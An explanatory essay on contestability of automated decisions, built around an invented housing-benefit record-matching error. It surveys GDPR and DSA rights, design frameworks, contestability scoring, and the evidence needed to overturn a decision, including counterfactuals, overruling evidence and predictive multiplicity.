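# Designing automated decision systems to be contestable

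## What does it mean for an automated decision to be contestable?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or shapes so strongly that staff rarely depart from its output. Public agencies stop benefits this way, banks freeze accounts, and online platforms remove posts. A system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions, or the system itself, with a real chance of changing them. The decision subject is the person or organisation the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the agency or company that uses the system and answers for its decisions. Courts and tribunals heard challenges to official decisions long before computers existed. Contestability entered the debate about automation largely through European data protection law, and in 2019 an Australian government paper proposed it as one of eight principles for ethical AI.

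In an invented example, Irene Novak works part-time in a school kitchen for €900 a month and receives €620 a month in housing benefit. Every month the city's benefits office runs a program that compares its list of claimants with the tax authority's payroll records. The program gives each pair of records a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to describe the same person, and treats any pair above 0.90 as a match. In March it matches Irene, with a score of 0.93, to Irena Novak, a nurse in another town who has the same date of birth and earns €2,150 a month. The program adds the nurse's wages to Irene's, the total passes the income limit of €1,400, and the benefit stops. No member of staff looks at the case. Irene receives a letter that gives a change in income as the only reason.

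### What Novak can dispute

She can start with the facts. Her file now shows earnings of €3,050 and she earned €900, which her payslips prove.

The earnings figure is wrong because the program inferred that two records describe one person. The records themselves are accurate, since the nurse did earn €2,150 and Novak's name and birth date are correct. If the office only corrects the figure, next month's run will match the two women again. Novak needs the office to unlink the records, and to get that she has to show that a matching method that works for most claimants fails for her.

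Novak can also object to the rule. If the score is a well-calibrated probability, seven in every hundred pairs that score 0.93 describe two different people, and she may think that error rate is far too high for a decision that affects her rent. The rule may also fit the law badly. If eligibility under the benefit statute is based on income a claimant actually receives, a payroll match is only a proxy for the legal test. *Challenging the Machine*, published in Lawfare by the organisers of a workshop of US officials, technologists and advocates, recommends that automated criteria never displace the legal ones. Where the legal test is "medical necessity", an applicant must be free to prove necessity with facts that the software ignores. By the same reasoning, Novak's bank statements should count even if the program has no field for them.

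Finally, she can dispute whether the city should use the program at all. Perhaps a city should never cut off rent support because of a data match without first asking the tenant. The workshop organisers also treat this kind of dispute as part of contestability, and for them designing for it begins with deciding whether to automate.

People disagree about how much a right to challenge should cover. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 of 116 published responses to the Australian proposal that dealt with appeals, remedies or contesting. The government had suggested that people should be able to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Many respondents also wanted people to be able to challenge how an organisation deploys the system, the role of its staff, the system's effects on whole groups, the training data and the decision rules. Most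 of these respondents were academics and companies, so the study records how institutions imagine a challenge and provides little evidence of what claimants want.

The respondents also saw a practical difficulty, which Novak's case illustrates. She can prove her own earnings, but to show that 0.90 is a bad cut-off she would need the results of thousands of other matches, which only the office has. Some respondents therefore proposed group actions, independent oversight and audits, and some objected to leaving the whole burden on the people harmed. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) accepts the need for system-wide regulation and argues for an individual right in addition to it. The two can support each other, since a single complaint may expose a fault that affects many people, provided that someone at the office investigates why the match went wrong as well as correcting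 the file.

### Explanation, recourse, oversight and redress

Several neighbouring ideas often pass for contestability.

Knowing why a decision was made is not enough to contest it. Novak could receive a perfect account of the matching method and still have nobody to send her payslips to. But contesting does depend on explanation, because she can hardly object to a decision she does not know about or cannot make sense of. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) reports that the Court of Justice of the EU took this view in 2025, when it described enabling people to contest decisions as the main purpose of the right to an explanation in data protection law. Some information is useful even though it explains nothing. Novak cannot learn how the program works from the score of 0.93, but she can tell from it that the office acted on a probability.

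Recourse concerns what a person can change about their situation to get a different decision next time. It assumes the first decision was correct. The usual tool is the counterfactual explanation, which states how the output would have differed had some input been different. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which is forward-looking and presumes that the parties cooperate, from contesting a past decision, which is adversarial because the person affected suspects an error that the decision-maker may prefer not to find.

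A counterfactual that is useless as advice can still be good evidence of a mistake. Suppose the letter had told Novak that she would have kept the benefit if her earnings had been €1,650 lower. She could not act on this, since she earns only €900, but she would see at once that the office had counted someone else's money as hers. However, many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. It might be equally true that she would have qualified with two more children, and telling her that would hide the mistake. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a mortgage applicant's file contains a wrong debt figure, and conclude that a lender would do better to show applicants their records and ask whether they are right.

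Human oversight means that staff monitor the system. A benefits officer might check fifty matches a week and switch the program off when too many prove wrong. The officer can catch errors that nobody has complained about, which no appeal can do. But Novak has no part in that work, and the officer will see her payslips only if there is some way to receive them.

Redress means repairing harm. By the time the office restores her benefit, Novak may owe two months' rent and a late fee. Reversing the decision stops further loss, but she also needs back payments and compensation for the loss she has already suffered. Many of the Australian respondents thought a right to contest was too weak without such remedies, and some wanted legislation to make them enforceable.

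### The right to contest, and two readings of it

The best-known legal duties to let people challenge automated decisions are European. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute must supply the safeguards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, hosting services must give reasons when they restrict content or accounts (Article 17), platforms must run an internal complaint system (Article 20), and users can turn to certified independent dispute settlement bodies (Article 21). Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The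 European Commission proposed amending it, but an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting a decision must mean more than asking for a person to look at it or voicing disagreement, because Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists human intervention and expressing a view as separate entitlements. Sarra draws on the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the point in a trial at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of the dispute for judgment. A contest in this sense is "an articulate act of defense". It carries rights to be heard, to present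 evidence and to receive an impartial decision, and the decision-maker has to provide for these rights within its own organisation.

Suppose Novak writes to say she has never worked as a nurse. A clerk opens the file, sees a score above the cut-off and confirms the decision. A human has intervened, but nobody has answered her argument, so Sarra would not call this a contest. Because Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, a company could also claim that the clerk's glance took the case outside the article and that Novak had already used her right to contest. Sarra replies that a bare confirmation leaves the automated decision in place, so Novak can still contest it; only a real change produces a new, human decision. This is one scholar's interpretation, and Sarra acknowledges that neither the GDPR's recitals nor the regulators' guidelines specify exactly what the right contains.

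Sarra also argues that the kind of explanation a person needs depends on what they dispute. A technical description explains how the system reached its output, while a justification gives the decision-maker's reasons for regarding the result as right. Novak might need the two matched records today and the reasons for the 0.90 cut-off next month, and no standard letter written in advance could cover both.

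Huang and Grote use the word far more narrowly. For them, a decision is contestable when the decision subject receives information good enough to support a demand that the decision-maker revoke it. "Revoke" here covers demands such as review, correction and rerunning the procedure. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, which takes much less evidence than overturning the decision would. They assume that the decision is fully automated and that the decision subject is a layperson. For practical reasons, they treat whether anyone should use the model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. Evidence that a model is fit for a whole population differs from evidence that one person can use about her own case. The burden differs too, since developers and authorities must show that the model is reliable, while the decision subject must find the error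 in her own decision.

The narrow definition is useful for identifying systems that only appear contestable. A decision-maker can build a complaints page and still withhold the one fact Novak needs to complain effectively, and by Huang and Grote's test that page provides no contestability. The definition is weaker on what happens after she complains. Huang and Grote recognise that meaningful contesting also depends on background conditions such as legal protections, but they leave those conditions outside the definition, whereas Sarra makes them central. The narrow definition also excludes her objections to the cut-off and to the program itself, which are the ones that would stop the same mismatch from recurring. The wider definition therefore suits a designer better, with Huang and Grote's test kept as a minimum requirement that the person get information she can use.

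### Two reasons for contestability, and where they part

One reason to let people challenge decisions is that challenges correct errors. Novak knows where she works, and the program lacks that information. The other reason is respect, because a person whose rent is at stake deserves a say in the decision, whatever the outcome. The Australian respondents split along similar lines. Some valued contestability in itself, and others valued it as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy.

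Metikoš and van Domselaar, writing about AI tools that assist judges, trace both reasons through theories of procedural justice. In the law-and-economics version, associated with the American jurist Richard Posner, a good procedure minimises the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. Suppose Novak's office makes 400 matches a month, 7% of them wrong, and a phone call to each claimant costs €15. The calls cost €6,000 and could prevent 28 wrongful stops, at about €214 each. That is a small cost compared with a lost €620 and a possible eviction. If the sum at stake were a €30 adjustment, the calls would not be worth making by the same arithmetic. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of trade-off. He argued that a person whom the law favours has a right to win even if society loses by it, although nobody has a right to the most accurate procedure that money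 could buy.

In theories based on dignity or on relationships, the procedure is valuable in itself. These theories rest on the idea that a person is more than an object of administration, and a large body of research in social psychology also supports the relational ones. People in those studies care about being treated fairly whether or not they win, and one influential explanation is that they infer their standing in the community from how officials treat them.

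The two reasons, error correction and respect, often support the same measures, but they differ when a claimant really did take a second job and the match is correct. Error correction gives the office no reason to spend an hour on that person, except that it is hard to know in advance who is right. Respect gives the office the same reason to spend that hour as it does in Novak's case. The two reasons also differ if the office writes a second program that spots doubtful matches and silently undoes them. Novak gets her money back, which should satisfy anyone who cares only about accuracy, but the office still hasn't shown her respect, because it has given her no notice, reasons or answer.

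They also require different explanations. To find a mistake, a person needs a faithful explanation of what the system did. Many common techniques produce only a plausible approximation of a complex model, so someone who relies on one to look for errors may challenge a factor that hardly affected the decision. A designer who wants people to find errors may therefore choose a simpler model that they can inspect directly, although it may sometimes be less accurate or cost more to develop. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that plausible reasons can be enough if the aim is participation. Human judges also give reasons that the parties can argue about, without disclosing the inner causes of their rulings.

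That comparison weakens outside the courtroom. A judge who relies on an AI tool still signs a set of reasons and can hear a reply to them. Nobody did that in Novak's case, so a plausible story about the program would give her something to discuss but nobody to hold accountable for it. Metikoš and van Domselaar report the objection that hearings built on unfaithful explanations can lend legitimacy to a faulty system while its mistakes continue. When a benefit is stopped, faithful information about the match therefore has to come first, and a courteous hearing cannot replace it.

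Offices face this choice more often because of limited money than because of theory. An office with a fixed budget can pay for better matching and regular audits, which help people who never complain, or for staff who listen and reply, which helps those who do complain. The design frameworks for contestable systems list features of both kinds. Before the payment stops, the office could send Novak the nurse's payroll entry and ask whether it is hers, which would be cheap and serve both reasons.

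## What do the design frameworks ask builders to do?

Researchers have written several guides for people who build automated decision systems. The earliest of these, *Designing Contestability* (Hirsch et al., 2017), focuses more on staff than on the people affected by decisions. It discusses machine learning in mental health care and describes contestability as people challenging machine predictions. Hirsch and colleagues expected models to keep making mistakes, some of them serious, so they wanted the staff responsible for a system to be able to intervene before a prediction took effect.

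Almada (2019), in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making*, extended the idea to the people affected by a system's decisions, and to an earlier stage of development. If a system is "contestable by design", users and third parties can obtain human intervention in a decision, and data subjects can dispute the assumptions behind the system while developers are still making them. Novak could then have objected to the matching method before anyone wrote the code. Vaccaro and colleagues (2019), in *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems*, called contestability a "deep system property", meaning a property of how people and software reach decisions together. On this account, a complaints form added to a finished program may achieve little, because the clerk who reads Novak's complaint cannot unlink two records if the program has no function for it.

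### Five features and six practices

In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) sorted passages from this literature into five system features and six development practices that designers can work from. To find the papers, they searched a database for articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021 on AI, design and dispute, followed citations to and from those papers, and kept the ones that described something a builder could do.

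Developers supply the built-in safeguards, which limit what a system may do on its own. In Novak's city, they could add a rule that prevents the system from stopping a benefit automatically when the two matched records show different home addresses. The nurse lives in another town, so with that rule Novak's case would have gone to an officer. Another safeguard in the literature is a second automated system that checks the first and passes any disagreement to a person.

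Interactive controls are mainly for the staff who operate the system. A benefits officer would see the score of 0.93 beside the two records and could reject the match. Novak might also get a control, such as a button in her online file to mark the nurse's wages as not hers. The button would count as a control even if she couldn't overrule the program, because Alfrink and colleagues include ways for people to add information to the data behind a decision.

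Explanations are for decision subjects, though staff need them too. Novak's letter should tell her that a program made the decision, which records it matched, which rule stopped the payment because of that match, why the office thinks the rule is a good one, and how to object. The office can write this letter only if it has kept the inputs, the rules and the state of the model from the day of the decision.

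The fourth feature is a request for human review. Novak sends her payslips to an officer who has the authority to unlink the records and must answer her argument. A tenants' association could make the request for her, or for forty tenants at once. A group request helps because officers who take appeals one by one can easily miss what the cases have in common. A successful request should lead to a reversal, a new decision or compensation.

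Tools for scrutiny let claimants, journalists, auditors and advocacy groups examine the system apart from any single decision. The office could publish how often matches at each score are wrong, how it chose the 0.90 cut-off, and which provision of the benefit statute each rule implements. Novak could use this material to challenge the cut-off.

The six practices are mostly work for developers. Four belong to particular stages of a system's life, while risk mitigation and third-party oversight apply throughout. *Ex-ante safeguards* come while the office is still deciding what to build. To protect future claimants, the office estimates the harm a wrongful stop would do and refuses to accept a finished program that lacks the means to contest its decisions. *Agonistic approaches* belong to design and data collection. The term comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks open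 conflict between legitimate adversaries serves democracy better than a consensus that hides their differences. Claimants or their representatives would argue with the developers, more than once, about how the data should represent them. *Quality assurance during development* serves both claimants and officers. Developers would test the matcher on people with similar names, check that officers can use the controls, and leave time to fix what they find.

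*Quality assurance after deployment* means that staff watch for groups of claimants that the program mismatches unusually often, and pass corrections and appeals back to the developers. *Risk mitigation* focuses on the people around the system, mostly by teaching officers and claimants what they can and cannot conclude from a match score. *Third-party oversight* gives regulators, auditors and civil society groups an ongoing role. If the company that sold the matcher has a legitimate reason to keep its code secret, a trusted outsider can inspect the code on behalf of everyone else.

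A careless city could release a poor matcher and rely on claimants to find the errors. Alfrink and colleagues recognize this danger and say the procedures must require designers to account for the decisions that led to a dispute. That helps, but the duty takes effect only after somebody has complained. The researchers also acknowledge that their framework has had little testing. Many of the papers they reviewed described no empirically tested intervention, and they offered their own list for others to validate.

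### What civil servants and designers made of it

Amsterdam already had some of these features in its parking enforcement. Camera cars read number plates and check them against a national register. An inspector looks at four photographs before a fine goes out, and drivers can see photographs on the website where they appeal. In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) used the framework to imagine a camera car that finds rubbish in the street. In their two-minute film, residents object to being watched, to a car that mistakes other objects for rubbish, and to an out-of-date model. The residents discuss their objections with a city representative, and the city changes the system.

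The researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, ten of them from urban innovation and research, and identified 13 challenges from the interviews. One is an objection to improving systems through complaints. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and get better service as a result. The real pilot project behind the film was partly an attempt to correct for this, and if the city adjusted the detector whenever residents complained, affluent residents would regain their advantage. Some interviewees still thought a single complaint could justify a change if it helped most citizens, but many wanted staff to interpret and weigh complaints first.

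Another obstacle was that staff, but not citizens, could report faults through the city's service management system, which is linked to its software development environment. The city also had no way to use citizens' feedback to retrain its machine-learning systems. Supplier contracts typically ran for three years, and the city sometimes had to wait for the next tender to impose new requirements. One civil servant said that colleagues were too quick to treat a persistent objector as a nuisance, and that ten similar complaints should make them look for a fault.

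That last obstacle is an attitude, and no feature on the list removes it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) makes a related criticism of the design literature, that it concentrates on mechanisms and pays too little attention to people's motives for contesting, organisational culture and the surrounding law. A benefits office could install every control in the framework and still employ managers who mark officers down for each match they reject.

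Alfrink and colleagues used the interviews to build a model of five "loops" through which citizens can influence a public system. Citizens can appeal a decision, help develop the software, or help make the policy behind it. In the other two loops, staff look for patterns across appeals and report them to the developers or to the policy-makers. Amsterdam put most of its effort into individual appeals and participation in development.

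Some invented figures for Novak's office show why the neglected loops matter. Suppose the program wrongly stops 28 benefits a month, and seven of those claimants appeal and win. The other 21 still have no benefit, and the program makes another 28 mistakes the next month. If an officer notices that the addresses differed in all seven cases, the developers can add the address rule. If that rule caught 20 of the 28 mistakes, it would help more people every month than the appeals did, including people who would never have complained.

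In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) then tried the ideas with professional designers. They put the features and loops on a large poster that presented public AI as an arena, a place where conflict is legitimate and useful. In five workshops at Dutch agencies, 18 designers used the poster to redesign a system that Amsterdam had planned for scoring reports of illegal holiday rentals, and produced ten sketches. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) has since used the same image of an arena.

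Requests for human review and tools for scrutiny each appeared, at least in part, in seven of the ten, and explanations in six. Monitoring of appeals appeared in only two, and only in part. One sketch contained none of the poster's seven mechanisms. So the designers, like the city, mostly left out the loops that would stop an error from recurring. This may be partly because they had well under an hour to draw and perhaps began with what an individual user sees. The study had no comparison group working without the poster, so it cannot show that the poster made the designs more contestable.

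The designers of two sketches came up with a yearly statement telling residents what data the city holds about them and what provisional risk score it has given them. Another group of designers thought it better to avoid wrong fines than to make them easy to correct, because correction takes a lot of effort even when human help is nearby.

### Scoring a system for contestability

In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) set out to measure contestability and define it formally, at two levels. At the level of explanations, every stakeholder must receive, for every decision, an explanation that they could use, given their abilities, to proceed to an available challenge. Novak's office fails this test because "a change in income" doesn't give her enough to proceed to a challenge. At the level of the system, every stakeholder must have at least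 one possible case in which a challenge would succeed, either by correcting the decision or by changing the system. This is a weak demand because the case Novak could win need not be the one she is in.

An overall measure combines the two levels with a success rate:

Contest(A) = α · (explanation level) + β · (system level) + γ · (lowest success rate of any stakeholder)

Here A is the system and α, β and γ are weights. Taking the lowest rate is useful because a high average could hide a group whose challenges never succeed. But most challenges to an accurate system should fail, so a low success rate does not by itself mean the system is hard to contest.

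For practical use, Moreira and colleagues propose a simpler score that leaves out success rates. An assessor gives the system points for each of eight properties, divides each result by the maximum, multiplies it by a weight and adds everything up to get a total between 0 and 1. They scored three examples themselves. The table gives the points for two, a hospital tool that helps radiologists read chest X-rays and a bank's system for deciding on personal loans.

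| Property | Weight | X-ray tool | Loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Explanation quality, rated by users | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
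| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.513 |

Moreira and colleagues report a score of 0.44 for the loan system, but their rows add up to 0.513. The X-ray tool scores higher than either figure, which is odd because loan applicants can appeal to a separate team at the bank, while patients have no formal way to appeal. The X-ray tool scores higher because of adaptivity and explanation quality. The loan system also gets full marks for safeguards, although, according to the accompanying description, the bank gives applicants no guarantee against retaliation.

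Adding the properties together lets strength in one make up for the absence of another. Openness and ease of contestation carry only 0.19 of the total weight, so a system that nobody can challenge could still score 0.81. Novak's office could reach that score with a transparent matching rule, excellent logs, outside auditors and regular retraining, and she would still have nowhere to send her payslips. Moreira and colleagues accept that the scoring is subjective and allow other weights, but changing the weights would not remove this problem. An assessor using the score would do better to make a working appeal route a condition of passing before adding up the other properties. Even then, the total would describe the means of contesting decisions, not how many decisions were wrongful.

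### Do the frameworks reduce wrongful decisions?

None of these studies measured that. The civil servants responded to a film about an imagined service, Amsterdam never fully piloted the rental system that the designers reworked, and Moreira and colleagues scored features. The civil servants and designers also took part as professionals, so their views cannot establish what a person in Novak's position could use. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes contesting AI as a set of practices that is only now emerging and is easier to imagine or propose than to observe. The frameworks are therefore good checklists of what scholars and practitioners consider necessary, and a builder who ignored them would probably miss something important. But they give no basis for predicting how many errors a feature will prevent or for deciding which feature to pay for first.

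Novak's city could test the address rule, the new letter and the review channel by introducing them in a randomly chosen half of its districts for six months and leaving the other half unchanged. Thirty days after each match, someone from outside the benefits office would phone the claimant to check whether the match was right and whether any wrongly stopped benefit had been restored, and would have any remaining error corrected. At 400 matches a month and €15 a call, this would cost a modest €36,000. Without the changes, each half of the city should have about 84 wrongful stops over the six months, enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. The callers would have to phone every matched claimant, including those who never appealed, because a better review channel could bring in more appeals even as mistakes fell. A count of appeals might therefore make the improved districts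 look worse.

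## What evidence should be enough to overturn an automated decision?

An officer who hears Novak's appeal needs a standard of proof. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) use mathematics to try to answer the harder question of what should justify reversal.

### When is a decision wrong?

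They begin with something the decision-maker wants to know and cannot observe. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y(i) be 1 if person i would repay and 0 if not. The *normatively correct* decision is then

d*(i) = y(i)

which means lending to everyone who would repay and to nobody else.

The bank has to decide before anyone knows who will repay, so it relies on features x, such as salary and existing debts. Let p(x) be the probability that a person with those features repays, and let τ be the threshold the bank has chosen. The *epistemically correct* decision, meaning the one that the available knowledge warrants, is

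d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

If a bank's threshold τ for the chance of repayment is 0.80, it correctly refuses a person whose features give her a 0.75 chance, even if she would have repaid. A bank that sets a threshold accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid, and Freiesleben and colleagues regard the choice of how many as an ethical one.

The bank does not know p exactly either, and its file on a person may contain errors. It has a trained model p̂ and a recorded set of features x̃. The *actual* decision is

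d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d.

Novak's case shows that a decision can be epistemically correct but normatively wrong. Here y is 1 if two records describe one person, the features are names and birth dates, and τ is 0.90. The match is normatively wrong because Novak is not the nurse. But if pairs like hers describe one person 93% of the time, it is epistemically correct. The program would then have worked as the office intended, given the data it had, and an appeals officer who checked only that would turn her down.

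"Normative" here refers only to the aims that the decision-maker has adopted, whether or not they are good. Freiesleben and colleagues use this narrow meaning because most disputes never reach a court, and someone negotiating with a bank is in a stronger position if she can show that the bank has failed by its own standards. This excludes some objections, such as Novak's view that the 0.90 cut-off is too low, because the definitions take that cut-off as given. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, and that an epistemically correct decision can still be unjust if the data reflect discrimination, but they leave those disputes to research on fairness.

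### Why an explanation of the model is rarely enough

Many researchers have hoped that explanations of a model would give people evidence to challenge its decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues test counterfactual explanations and two other popular kinds, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores for cases similar to the person's, to estimate which features raise or lower the score. Anchors searches for a short list of conditions under which similar cases nearly always get the same decision. The person compares each explanation with common sense and looks for a conflict.

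Such conflicts do occur. Using a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records, the researchers trained a decision tree that refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for more money should not help. The conflict does not show which decision was wrong, since perhaps the applicant should have received neither loan. It was also easy to find fault with this tree, because the researchers let it overfit. It was right in 68% of test cases, slightly worse than approving everyone, because 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks.

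In a toy example, each of a bank's applicants has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment. The threshold is 0.5, so the bank should lend to everyone with x above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong. It gives a score of 2x to applicants with x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x to the rest, so the bank lends to people with x between 0.25 and 0.75. Two applicants count as similar if their x values differ by less than 0.1.

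A bank approves loans for applicants who score above 0.5. It refuses an applicant whose input value of 0.20 gives her a score of 0.40. She learns that a value of 0.26 would have scored 0.52 and got her the loan. (Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25, which scores exactly 0.5 and so would not pass.) She objects that two people so alike should receive the same decision. She is right, but both should be refused, so the bank's decision about her is correct and its mistake is approving the person at 0.26.

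The same model also gives a score of 0.40 to an applicant at 0.80 and refuses her a loan. She is told that at 0.74 she would have scored 0.52 and got the loan. Her explanation and complaint look just like the other woman's, but her refusal is wrong because she has an 80% chance of repaying. An appeals officer who had only the two explanations could not tell which applicant to approve.

LIME provides even weaker grounds for overturning a decision. For an applicant at 0.60, it would show that a higher x lowers the score, which is the reverse of the truth. The scores around her are wrong, but every decision between 0.50 and 0.70 is still right.

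Suppose that anyone with large savings should get a loan, and that an anchor shows the model refusing nearly everyone who wants more than three years to repay. If enough similar applicants meet both conditions, the model must be refusing some of them wrongly. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for Anchors, the common-sense rule does not cover the person refused. If a correct rule did cover her, the refusal would be wrong, but she could prove that from the rule alone, without the anchor.

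Huang and Grote identify one kind of case in which a counterfactual is stronger evidence. They think a rejected job applicant can demand that the employer revoke the decision, however accurate the model is, if he would have got an interview had he been white and everything else stayed the same. Freiesleben and colleagues examine only accuracy, so their result does not apply to this reason for revoking a decision.

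It can be hard to find the right counterfactual, though. A Black woman who was denied an interview might also have been denied one if she were a white woman or a Black man, but been given one if she were a white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the field.

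### A wrong input that made the difference

The clearest ground for reversal is an error in the file that changed the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if the person can show that her recorded features are wrong and the decision-maker's own model gives a different decision for the correct ones. One of their examples is a public record that belongs to someone else with the same name. The proof makes the strong assumption that the model is correct, but a bank that denied this would have to explain why it uses the model.

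This ground applies when Novak disputes the income calculation. Using the figure from her payslips, she qualifies for the benefit under the office's rule, and nobody has to estimate a probability. If she had earned €1,500, just over the limit, her file would still be wrong, but correcting it wouldn't restore the benefit.

A claimant needs to know whether correcting an error would change the decision. She can work this out herself if the rule is a simple income limit, but not if a model combines forty inputs. For such cases, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend *what-if access*, which lets her try a limited number of alternative values and see the result.

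People who can try different values can game the system by looking for ones that produce the decision they want. Huang and Grote worry that already privileged people will find it easiest to adjust their circumstances to suit a model. With enough queries, someone might also reconstruct the model or infer private data about other people.

Requiring proof limits the first danger. Novak might discover that earnings of €1,390 would pass, but she would still need payslips for €1,390. Proof is a weaker safeguard when people can easily change a feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. An applicant could borrow money from a relative to raise a bank balance for the week of the application, and the bank statement would be genuine. An office could reduce the risk by limiting the number of queries and accepting them only about values that a person disputes in her own file. But limiting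 the number of queries would also reduce her chance of finding the error.

### Evidence from outside the model

When Novak disputes the match itself, she has no wrong input to point to, because both records are accurate. What she needs is *overruling evidence*, meaning information that the model does not use and that would change the decision if it did. If X is the model's set of features and E is the new information, E is overruling evidence when

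d_X(x) ≠ d_X,E(x, e).

Suppose that among pairs of records with similar names, the same birth date and addresses in different towns, only 20% describe the same person. Once the office takes the addresses into account, the probability that the two records describe one person falls from 0.93 to 0.20. This is below the office's own cut-off for linking records, so it must unlink them.

Huang and Grote describe a similar case, although they do not use the term. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that the risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets are often low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. He could tell from the explanation which medical fact to bring, even though the explanation could not prove the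 prediction wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues defend the use of overruling evidence with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. They also offer a proof that decisions based on more features are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on fewer, provided the probabilities are exact. As stated, the result holds only for a threshold of 0.5.

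At Novak's cut-off of 0.90, better evidence can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose the office has linked 100 pairs that score 0.94, six of them wrongly. New evidence shows that 50 of the pairs are certain matches and lowers the other 50 to 0.88. The office unlinks those 50, including 44 true matches, so its mistakes rise from six to 44. However, the six wrong links had caused tenants to wrongly lose their rent support, while the 44 missed matches mean the office overlooks claimants' second wages. A cut-off of 0.90 makes sense if linking two different people is nine times as bad as missing a true match. With that weighting, the harm falls from 54 units to 44. The principle therefore holds if the office counts harm instead of mistakes.

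In practice, no office has a model that can process every document a claimant might send. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the claimant must then explain why the document matters, and that the two sides will often negotiate. Their proof also concerns evidence that the decision-maker considers whether it helps or hurts the claimant, but a claimant will naturally send only what helps her. The officer should therefore ask for documents that would exist if the claimant were wrong. If Novak did have a nursing job, her bank statements for March would probably show the salary.

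Some decisions are wrong even though no evidence against them exists at the time. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a loan applicant with hopeless finances who would later win the lottery and repay. Benefit cases are often easier because they depend on present facts, such as whether Novak works as a nurse. Once the office has established that she does not, it should reverse the decision without asking whether 0.93 was a reasonable score.

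### Equally good models that disagree

Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws. Retraining the model with a different seed may leave its overall accuracy unchanged but change the decisions for some people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Freiesleben and colleagues count two models as equally good if they come from the same training process, use the same data and meet the same performance requirement.

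Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and for one applicant 37 approve and 63 reject. Given her features and the threshold, one of the two answers is epistemically correct. If it is approval, 63 models are wrong; if it is rejection, 37 are wrong. Either way at least 37 are wrong. In general,

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

and here the estimate of the right-hand side is 0.37.

This is the probability that a model drawn at random from the bank's training process would decide this applicant's case incorrectly, assuming her file is accurate. It is neither the chance that she will repay nor the chance that her rejection is wrong. Her rejection is wrong only if approval is the correct answer, and the split between the models does not show whether it is. Freiesleben and colleagues include multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal, but the bound better supports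 the more modest conclusion that the outcome depended on a choice the bank cannot defend and that someone should look at her case again.

A low figure is no reason for confidence either, because all 100 models might share a mistake that comes from the data. If the benefits office retrained its matcher 100 times, every version might link Novak to the nurse, because every version would compare the same names and birth dates. The estimate would then be zero even though Novak is not the nurse. The estimate also tends to be too low. If the models' true split were even, the smaller group in a sample of 100 would average about 46 rather than 50.

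A bank could object that equally good models will disagree about applicants close to the threshold wherever the bank sets it. If disagreement were enough to win a loan, the bank would in effect have lowered its threshold, and other applicants would now be close to the new one. Some approved applicants are also close to the threshold, and their approvals are just as doubtful, but none of them will appeal.

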